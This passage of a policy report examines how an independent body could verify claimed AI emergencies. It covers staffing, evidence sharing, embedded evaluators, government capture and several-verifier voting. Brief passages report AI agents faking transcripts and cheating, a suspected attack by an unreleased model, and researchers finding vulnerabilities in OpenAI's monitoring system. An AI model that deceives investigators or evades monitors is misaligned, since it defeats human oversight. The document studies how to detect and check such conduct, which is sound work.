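Governments may not need a treaty for the network to do this job. Chatham House points out that international organizations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree, and suggests that a UN office could write one for cross-border AI incidents. The network is a looser group than a UN office, so each member would probably have to adopt the protocol itself. Because a protocol would not let anyone seize a transcript, national legislatures would also have to give their institutes powers like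 those the EU already has.

The network would next need a standby team. Wijk and colleagues managed with three people, but they had six days on site, spread over almost three weeks. If the network wanted 12 investigators ready at all times, and each person could be on call one week in six, it would need 72 people, or about seven from each member. Britain could probably spare seven, but a small institute might have to commit most of its technical staff. A common fund would be fairer than expecting every member to send the same number. The team would also need security clearances, tested software and regular drills before its first real case.

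Members would then need an agreement on sharing evidence. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, customers' personal data and working passwords, so the agreement should specify where the evidence stays and who may read it, and forbid using it for other purposes. It should also prevent the country that supplied the evidence from vetoing the finding. The United States would have to license named foreign investigators in advance, because the June export-control order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Under that order, a Korean member of the standby team could not have accessed the models even with Anthropic's consent. A president could still cancel those licenses, but cancelling them in the middle of an investigation would be much more conspicuous than refusing them beforehand.

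The last change is a recusal rule to keep members from judging cases in which they have a stake. A member should have no say in the finding if its agency was running the agents, or if its government made the claim or wants powers because of it. The rule is harder to apply to a developer's home country. Excluding the United States from every case about an American model would leave out the government best able to make the company preserve its records. The United States could instead collect evidence while another member watches, and take no part in the judgment.

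| Case | Who steps aside | Who might lead |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's own test in July 2026 | Britain, including as coordinator | Canada or Singapore |
| The US government wants to shut down data centers after the billing attack | The United States, except to collect evidence | Britain |
| A British minister blames an American model for a hospital failure | Britain; the United States collects evidence only | The EU AI Office, if the model is on the EU market |

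In the hospital case, the rule would exclude the members with the closest ties to the leading developers. The others would need enough experience to manage without them, and they could start getting it before any legislature acts. Britain has the transcripts from July. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, Canada, Japan and Singapore could each investigate that incident from scratch, without seeing the British conclusions, and then compare their findings.

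## Dependence on the developers under investigation

A verifier could exclude every government with a stake in the outcome and still depend on the company it is investigating. The verifier needs people who understand the company's systems, AI tools strong enough to read the evidence, and a lot of computing power. It also needs the company's goodwill, unless the law compels the company to cooperate.

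### People

Many of the people who know how to investigate advanced models have worked for companies that build them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025 after serving as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

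An investigator who has worked with a developer's models will notice things that others miss. But one who owns the developer's shares, or hopes to work there next year, has a reason to prefer the more favorable of two plausible explanations. Friendships can have the same effect. Such ties are not evidence that an investigator has acted improperly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. That seems right, but accounting firms have far more qualified people to choose from.

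Public bodies struggle to compete for these people. The main American civil service pay scale has a maximum of just under $200,000 a year, and in 2025 UK AISI advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Leading developers commonly advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not including shares.

METR is a charity and can pay more than a government, but hiring has also been a concern. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement of its plans, made taking on audits partly conditional on finding the right people without slowing its research. Money now seems less of an obstacle. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR tells donors that it takes no donations from employees of leading AI companies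 or at their direction. As worded, this rule doesn't cover a company's outside investors.

Even with that money, METR's teams are small. Its recent study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. A team that small has to accept some of what the company's engineers tell it.

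Higher pay would help a public verifier, and Congress already lets bank regulators pay more than the ordinary scale. An extra $200,000 for each of the 72 people in the network's proposed standby team would cost $14.4 million a year. The verifier should also bar its staff from owning shares in developers and keep them off cases about recent employers. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar rule would make the verifier's jobs harder to fill, unless it paid people during the wait.

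### AI tools

Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of the main model under investigation, to read the transcripts. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a flaw that led one model to treat cheating as normal could lead its sibling to describe the cheating as normal, even without any intent to deceive.

There is some experimental evidence of such favoritism. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and people, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. Summaries of news articles are very different from transcripts of a break-in, but the finding is a reason to look for a reader other than the model that produced the transcripts.

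Using a rival's model as the verifier would sacrifice little ability and might cost about the same. But OpenAI would have to let that model read its agents' raw reasoning, so the model would need to run where the rival could not see the text. Models from different companies can also share blind spots. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

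Suppose the sibling model and the rival's model each miss 20% of incriminating passages. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the passages get past both models. If the rival's model misses half of the passages that the sibling misses, 10% get past both.

The verifier can do as Hugging Face did and run an open-weight model on its own machines, which doesn't require any developer's permission. Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than closed ones, which matters most in long transcripts where an agent's purpose becomes clear only after hundreds of steps.

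Investigators can read only a tiny share of the material, so they have to choose their spot checks carefully. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If investigators read only the passages that an assistant flags, they will find its false alarms but not what it missed, so they should also read a random sample of what it marked harmless. They could also plant 50 invented orders to attack in copies of the transcripts and count how many the assistant finds.

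| Remedy | Cost | Loss of ability | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | Similar to the suspect company's model, plus a secure place to run it | Little | Shared blind spots; the rival may gain from a harsh finding |
| Open-weight model | Chips and engineers, ready in advance | Some, especially on long transcripts | More missed evidence |
| Human spot checks | About 50 hours per million tokens | None on the passages people read | People can read very little |

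It is probably best to have a rival's model and an open-weight model read everything separately, and to have people read the passages on which the models disagree. The suspect company's model can still help explain unfamiliar code. Investigators should also be careful with the company's monitoring software. In October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

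### Computing power

Reading on this scale takes a lot of computing. If a verifier has 1,300 transcripts averaging three million tokens each, it has 3.9 billion tokens to read. A machine that reads 10,000 tokens a second would need four and a half days to go through them once. It would need 54 days for twelve separate searches, the number that Wijk and colleagues ran. Fifty such machines could finish all twelve in about 26 hours.

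OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models and let them send requests at an unusually high rate. With an ordinary customer's limit, they would have run fewer searches and might have missed the faked transcripts, but few people would have called the limit obstruction.

The $400,000 of free use was worth less than 1% of the money METR had raised by August, so a well-funded verifier could pay for such use itself. The verifier should reserve machines with a cloud firm that has not invested in the developer. A levy on all large developers could cover the cost without making the verifier dependent on any one of them.

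When an unreleased model exists only on its developer's machines, investigators need the developer's cooperation to rerun it, however much funding they have. The law could require the developer to give them a fixed amount of computing for these reruns, at the same priority as its own incident team. Without such a rule, the developer could delay a rerun by saying that its chips were in use.

### Goodwill

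Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They admit that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone, which can make a report seem milder even if it keeps every fact. The published report was still hardly mild, and the investigators deserve great credit for choosing to disclose the pressure. But readers can't judge how much the tone changed, because they have only the final version.

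A verifier could send every draft to an outside reviewer, who would publish a list of the changes the developer requested. A legal right to the developer's records would help more.

Working with several developers also makes a verifier less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could have continued if one had withdrawn. But when an incident involves one developer's agents, the other developers cannot supply the transcripts.

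### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun letting outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access". Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

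A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo.

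| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access close to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
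| Veto | None over METR's reports | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its principles for such work say that a developer should get time to fix a problem first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, but a government that has to make a decision within days needs at least a warning that the flaw exists.

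OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes a plan for METR to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and to set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. A developer that can afford to buy its evaluator also has an unusual kind of influence over it, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

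OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

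The main suspect in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased model, and a verifier bound by Transluce's terms could have published nothing about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a legislature deciding on emergency powers would not see them.

Anthropic's terms look better, but even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list what was missing. The study began in August, before the October announcement, and its terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public. When a British parliamentary committee wrote to ask about the redactions, Anthropic refused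 to supply the full report or the missing information. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR received access from Anthropic but still disagreed with it on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

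Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The main difference, as Gyges points out, is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. But legal authority doesn't guarantee toughness. An internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that examiners stationed inside banks were often too deferential to the banks.

In an emergency, embedded evaluators would be useful witnesses. They already have accounts and know whom to ask, so they could help preserve evidence within minutes and brief the verifier that evening. Other people should judge the company, because the evaluators may have spent months working beside its staff.

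### What air crash investigators do about manufacturers

The NTSB has only about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every part of every aircraft, so it appoints the airline, the manufacturers and often the unions as "parties" to an investigation. Their engineers examine the wreckage under the direction of the board's lead investigator. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The parties can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

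The board can punish a party that breaks the rules. After Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a door panel that blew off a 737 in January 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering. Boeing still had to answer the board's questions.

Withholding evidence is harder to punish because investigators may not know that it exists. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people aboard. The board concluded that vapor in the center fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated the fuel. Boeing, which was helping the investigators, had studied this kind of heating in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but did not give them the study until 1999, almost three years after the crash. The company called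 this an oversight and said that its military division had done the work.

The board found the cause despite the missing study. In 1997 it had leased another 747, flown it under similar conditions and measured the temperatures in the tank. A RAND study that the board commissioned warned at about the same time that parties to an investigation are often likely to be sued over the same crash, and urged the board to use more outside experts.

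An AI verifier could copy much of this system. In the billing example, it might appoint the AI company, the electricity supplier and the cloud firm as parties. The supplier's engineers would have good reason to challenge a convenient explanation from the AI company, and the AI company's engineers could point out weak passwords that the supplier had not mentioned. The verifier should also make each party swear that it has searched all its divisions for earlier tests and incidents of the same kind.

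Investigators who suspect an unreleased model caused an incident can get another copy only from its developer, whereas the NTSB could lease a second 747 from somebody other than Boeing.

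## Capture by governments that want the powers

A developer can withhold evidence from investigators, but a government can often fire them. This matters less after ordinary accidents, because a president rarely gains from a particular explanation of a plane crash. In a claimed AI emergency, the government that wants new powers may also choose the verifier's members, pay for their work and supply the intelligence they rely on. If the energy secretary in the power grid example could have replaced the investigators at hour 30, the new ones might have reported that an overloaded power line was a second attack.

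### Appointments and dismissals

American presidents gained much more control over independent agencies in 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They reasoned that anyone who exercises the president's executive power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Federal Reserve governors kept their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new verifier would not have.

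A judge has since applied the ruling to the NTSB, the best model for a verifier's legal powers. President Trump fired Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair, in May 2025 with a brief email that gave no reason. Brown sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge dismissed his case on October 31, 2026 because NTSB members also exercise executive power. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reported in February that Brown's replacement would serve the rest of a term ending on December 31, so Brown would have had two months left even if he had won.

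The administration fired a second NTSB member, the Republican Todd Inman, in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the White House accused him of misconduct, but he denied it and called the firing "a political hit job". There is no sign that either firing was meant to change a crash finding. But investigators who can lose their jobs this way may well be more cautious when the president has a stake in their findings.

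The Supreme Court left one possible way to protect a verifier's members from being fired by the president. It contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress legislate. Congress could therefore put the verifier in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove. It could examine records and publish findings, and congressional committees could issue subpoenas for it. It probably could not fine a developer or order one to freeze its logs. Giving a verifier more power over developers therefore makes it easier for a president to fire its members. A verifier under Congress might also face pressure from whichever party controls Congress.

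### Budgets and the choice of cases

A government can also stop an investigation by withholding money. In autumn 2025, the White House budget office refused to release funds for the council that supports federal inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies. Several of their websites went offline, including pages for reporting wrongdoing. The budget office later released some of the money. A verifier that rents chips and keeps staff on call could be unable to work within days of losing its funding.

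The Cyber Safety Review Board depended on the Department of Homeland Security for its existence. In January 2025 the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board's members, who were investigating how a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. The department said it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. It told the members they could reapply, according to Gizmodo. But a former member said new members would probably have to start the investigation over (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department predicted that the new committees would tell it what it wanted to hear.

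In May 2025 four senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2025). The board does not appear to have resumed work since. The dismissals stopped the Salt Typhoon inquiry, though it may not have been the target, because the department dismissed every committee at once.

Officials had steered the board away from a case before. When President Biden created the board, he ordered it to first review the Russian hack of federal agencies through SolarWinds software. Officials gave it a different case, and it never did the SolarWinds review. The department later said that others had already studied the hack closely. That may be true, but a verifier that needs permission to open a case cannot investigate a claim that the government does not want investigated.

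### Secret evidence

Suppose the government tells the verifier that an intercepted message proves a foreign state's AI attacked the grid, but refuses to share the message. The verifier can either ignore evidence that may be genuine or repeat a claim it has not checked.

American courts faced a similar problem after an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948. The crash killed several people, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government replied that releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. One engineer's daughter obtained a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

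At least some of the verifier's members should have security clearances and a legal right to see the original intelligence, including its sources. The verifier could also publish two probabilities that the claimed emergency is real, one with the secret evidence and one without it. If these were 70% and 15%, the public would know that the case for emergency powers depended almost entirely on evidence outsiders could not test.

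### Pressure on developers

A government that cannot control the verifier may still be able to intimidate the company that holds the evidence. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude, not about an incident, but it shows how much pressure a government can apply to a company.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

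The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). According to the order, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Its main argument was that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. In court, the government backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

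Anthropic lost a parallel case a month later. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different law. The majority found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

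Suppose a developer's transcripts show that an emergency the president has announced did not happen. The company would know that the government can cut off its federal business within days, while winning in court might take six months. So it might hand over the transcripts slowly, or agree to a vague statement that its model had "contributed" to the event. Officials might not need a legal order, as the White House's request to keep new models from British testers showed.

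Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum, is also the official building the government's new system for AI incident reports. A developer might reasonably hesitate to send him evidence that contradicts the administration.

### Why a captured verifier is worse than none

In the earlier illustration, an honest verifier's confirmation raised the probability that a claim was true from 10% to 50%. A captured verifier confirms whatever the government asserts, so its confirmation provides no information and the probability stays at 10%. But anyone who thinks the verifier is honest will believe it is 50%. Under the thresholds suggested earlier, taking control of every large data center requires a probability of 33%, so a government that would fall well short without a verifier would appear to have met the legal test with a captured one.

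The Soviet Union used an official inquiry in this way. In January 1944 a commission of eminent Soviet figures, led by the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko, reported that German troops had shot thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. The Soviet secret police had killed them. Soviet prosecutors submitted the commission's report as evidence at the Nuremberg trials, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1990. The report did not convince everyone, and the Nuremberg judgment left Katyn out, but the Soviet government could cite it as an official finding for decades.

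Partial capture would be harder to notice. A verifier could investigate 20 minor claims honestly, earn a high accuracy score, and yield to government pressure only on the one claim its government cared about. Its good record would make the false finding more persuasive. People who later discovered the deception might refuse to believe the next warning, even if it was true.

A government could also want a real emergency denied, perhaps to protect a favored company or avoid alarm before an election. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, White House officials persuaded the Environmental Protection Agency to add reassurances to its early statements about the air in Lower Manhattan and to remove warnings. The agency's inspector general revealed this two years later.

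Denying a real attack also requires less cooperation than confirming an invented one. Officials may only need to leave the case unopened or the verifier's seats empty. A false confirmation requires somebody to sign a report that contradicts the logs, and the cloud firm or the victim may still have copies of them.

### Testing the safeguards

Staggered terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once, but only if members can finish their terms. Jocelyn Samuels, whom Trump removed from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, relied on its staggered terms in her lawsuit. She dropped the case a week after the Slaughter ruling because the ruling left her "without a viable path forward", according to Olson and Savage's *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* (2026). Members of the National Science Foundation's board also serve staggered terms, and the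 administration fired all 22, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*.

If the president, Congress and the courts each chose some of the members, no single politician could fill the verifier with allies. But the US Supreme Court has long held that Congress cannot appoint people who exercise executive power, so this arrangement would probably work only for a verifier limited to investigating and reporting.

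Voting rules look more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority. The median rule used in the grid example offers little protection against capture, because three dishonest members out of five can set the median wherever they like. For the broader powers, a statute could instead require four of the five members to submit estimates above the threshold. The requirement should stay at four even when seats are vacant. Otherwise, a president could fire opponents until the remaining allies were enough to meet it.

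A strict voting rule can also silence an honest verifier. When Trump fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, the board lost its quorum. Its one remaining member could still publish a report, but not on the board's behalf, according to Brookings, a think tank. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum. Ryan (2026) reported in August, in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, that it would fall to exactly three unless somebody filled a seat by October 2.

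If the verifier's findings were only advice, a government making a false claim would benefit from emptying the verifier's seats. If its emergency powers lapsed without a finding, the government would lose them by doing so. A legislature could still vote to extend the powers if the emergency was real.

Advance funding would protect the verifier from threats to cut its annual budget. A reserve covering two months' costs would let it finish the 30-day report on a claim already under investigation. A right to open cases and publish without permission would have helped the Cyber Safety Review Board more than almost anything else, at least until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. Judges and legislators can use recorded dissents to decide which evidence to ask about, and recording them costs nothing, though a president may fire likely dissenters first.

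Foreign members don't depend on the president for their jobs. American law would probably bar them from making binding decisions, but they could attend as observers and publish their own estimates. The government would still control their visas and their access to the evidence.

Whistleblower protection has weakened in the United States. Federal employees normally appeal retaliation to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The day after the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court declined to review the firing of one of that board's members, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling mentioned no exception for ordinary civil service protections. The verifier's staff could therefore be vulnerable too. They would be safer with a right to sue directly in federal court and a lawful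 way to show classified evidence to Congress.

A president can also break the law. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. That September a judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could then have given notice and fired them again. The table assumes an executive that is willing to break the law in this way.

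| Safeguard | If the executive ignores the law |
|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Fail: the president dismisses members early |
| Appointment by several branches | Mostly fails, although dismissed members can speak publicly |
| Advance funding | Fails once officials block payments, unless the verifier holds a reserve elsewhere |
| Right to open cases and publish | Partly survives: officials can lock the offices but cannot recall a published report |
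| Recorded dissent | Survives if the dissenter publishes before being dismissed |
| Foreign members | Can still publish from abroad, but may lose access to the evidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Fails to save jobs; evidence already given to Congress or a court remains there |

The safeguards that hold up best put information beyond the executive's reach early. The verifier should therefore deposit copies of its evidence with a court on the first day and publish on a fixed schedule, so that people notice if a report is missing.

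### Is an insulated verifier itself a danger?

*The executive branch needs an executive*, an opinion article by Rogers (2026), argues against such insulation: "Voters can fire a president, not a commissioner." The U.S. Supreme Court similarly argued that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

The argument is strong for the FTC, which writes binding rules and seeks penalties in the billions of dollars. A verifier would only estimate how likely a claim is to be true, but that could still give it considerable power, even if nobody calls that power executive. If the law sets a threshold of 33%, five unelected people who wrongly report 30% could prevent an elected government from stopping a real attack.

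Elected legislators should therefore set the thresholds and be able to override a finding by a recorded vote. They should also be able to remove a member of the verifier for misconduct, but only by a majority too large for one party to reach alone. Members would serve a single fixed term, and outsiders would score their past estimates. Even with these rules, the verifier would be less accountable than a president, but it would also have much less power to abuse.

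Voters can hold a president responsible for a false emergency only if they find out that it was false. If the president's appointees have the only copies of the transcripts, voters may never learn whom to blame.

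## One authoritative body or several verifiers

If a country has only one verifier, a government that wants a false finding has to control only one office. With three verifiers, each in a different country or branch of government, it would have to control at least two. But three verifiers can also contradict one another while an incident is still happening, for example while AI agents are deleting accounts.

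A single body can start sooner, because nobody has to negotiate who does what. The developer's engineers may be the only people who can stop the agents, and interviews by three bodies would keep them from that work longer than interviews by one. Separate teams can also destroy each other's evidence, for instance if one restarts a server before another has copied its memory. Every extra body holds another copy of the developer's secrets. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of three has a leak is almost 6%. A single report also gives ministers only one set of probabilities, so they cannot pick the set they prefer.

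Several verifiers can catch each other's mistakes and are more credible to rival states than a single one. The Chinese government might take an American finding against a Chinese model more seriously if Brazilian and Indian investigators agreed. A single international body also depends on a mandate that a powerful state may be able to end. In November 2017 Russia vetoed a renewal of the mandate of the international team that identified users of chemical weapons in Syria. The team had recently blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack.

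### What extra opinions are worth

Suppose three verifiers each confirm 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority rule would then accept 2.8% of false claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two verifiers being wrong, plus 0.1³ for all three) and, by the same calculation, 97.2% of true ones. A unanimity rule would accept only 0.1% of false claims, but it would also accept only 72.9% of true ones.

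Suppose there is also a 5% chance that something all three verifiers rely on, such as a forged log, makes a false claim look true to all of them. The majority's rate of false confirmations becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%.

| Rule | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | False claims confirmed, with a 5% chance of misleading shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
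| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 30.7% |

Independent evidence matters more than the number of verifiers, because adding verifiers does little to reduce the shared error. A majority of seven would still confirm 5.3% of false claims, and no number of verifiers could get the rate below 5%. If investigators found a separate set of records that cut the shared error to 1%, a majority of three would confirm only 3.8% of false claims.

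Physicists had this problem in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy seemed to show neutrinos traveling faster than light. Its large team had spent months checking the analysis, but the main fault was a loose cable that distorted the timing data. A separate detector in the same laboratory found no such effect.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and nobody asked for emergency powers. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks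 to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, and the public had to take the reason on trust.

British and Australian agencies joined the American call for faster upgrades (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), and the European Commission shared the concern (Claessens, 2026, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). A government can endorse an upgrade without checking the mathematics behind the discovery, so this apparent support does not show that any of them verified it.

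The clearest outside confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

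This second opinion was probably more independent on whether the mathematical argument was valid than on whether the discovery was new. A mathematical argument, unlike a server log, contains its own evidence. If the NCSC received the full argument, its experts could check every step without trusting the NSA, and their judgment that it was valid deserves a lot of weight. Martin does not report whether they received it. They would have found it much harder to establish that the discovery was new, since an intelligence agency could have known about the weaknesses for years and kept quiet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA had, but acknowledges that only people with access to classified information can answer. Whitehouse's confirmation added no information about who had found the weaknesses or when.

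The two companies' separate discoveries could be better corroboration, because each company was testing its own models. But their statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, and without the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether a rumor about one company's work prompted the other's search.

Silence from other experts doesn't count as agreement either. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Outsiders could only guess at the details. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on a common type of encryption key. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

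Anthropic had handled another discovery more openly a few weeks earlier. On November 16 it gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on November 30, the day Anthropic published the results. The group concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks. Cryptographers in China can check that conclusion as easily as those in the United States.

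An outside team can sometimes test a secret attack without learning how it works. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a full attack is very easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The companies could keep the code secret if the NCSC generated new keys that no known method can break and asked them to work out the secret half of each. Correct answers would show that the attack worked, even if the NSA delivered them. But if an attack is too slow to run, experts need to see the mathematics.

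### One lead investigator with foreign representatives

International aviation has used a compromise between one investigator and several since 1951. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, puts the country where a plane crashes in charge of the investigation. The country that registered the plane and the home countries of the airline, designer and manufacturer may each appoint an accredited representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and bring advisers, such as the manufacturer's engineers. Their countries normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report. The lead country must either amend the report to reflect the comments or, if the country that made them wishes, attach them.

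In the billing example, the electricity supplier's country would lead, and the home countries of the AI company and the cloud firm would send representatives. The comment period would have to shrink to perhaps 12 hours. Under the recusal rule suggested for the AI institute network, a lead government that wanted emergency powers would hand the investigation to another country. Annex 13 permits such transfers. Ukraine handed its investigation to the Netherlands after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukrainian territory in 2014. But the annex does not require a country to step aside, and Iran led the inquiry after its own forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

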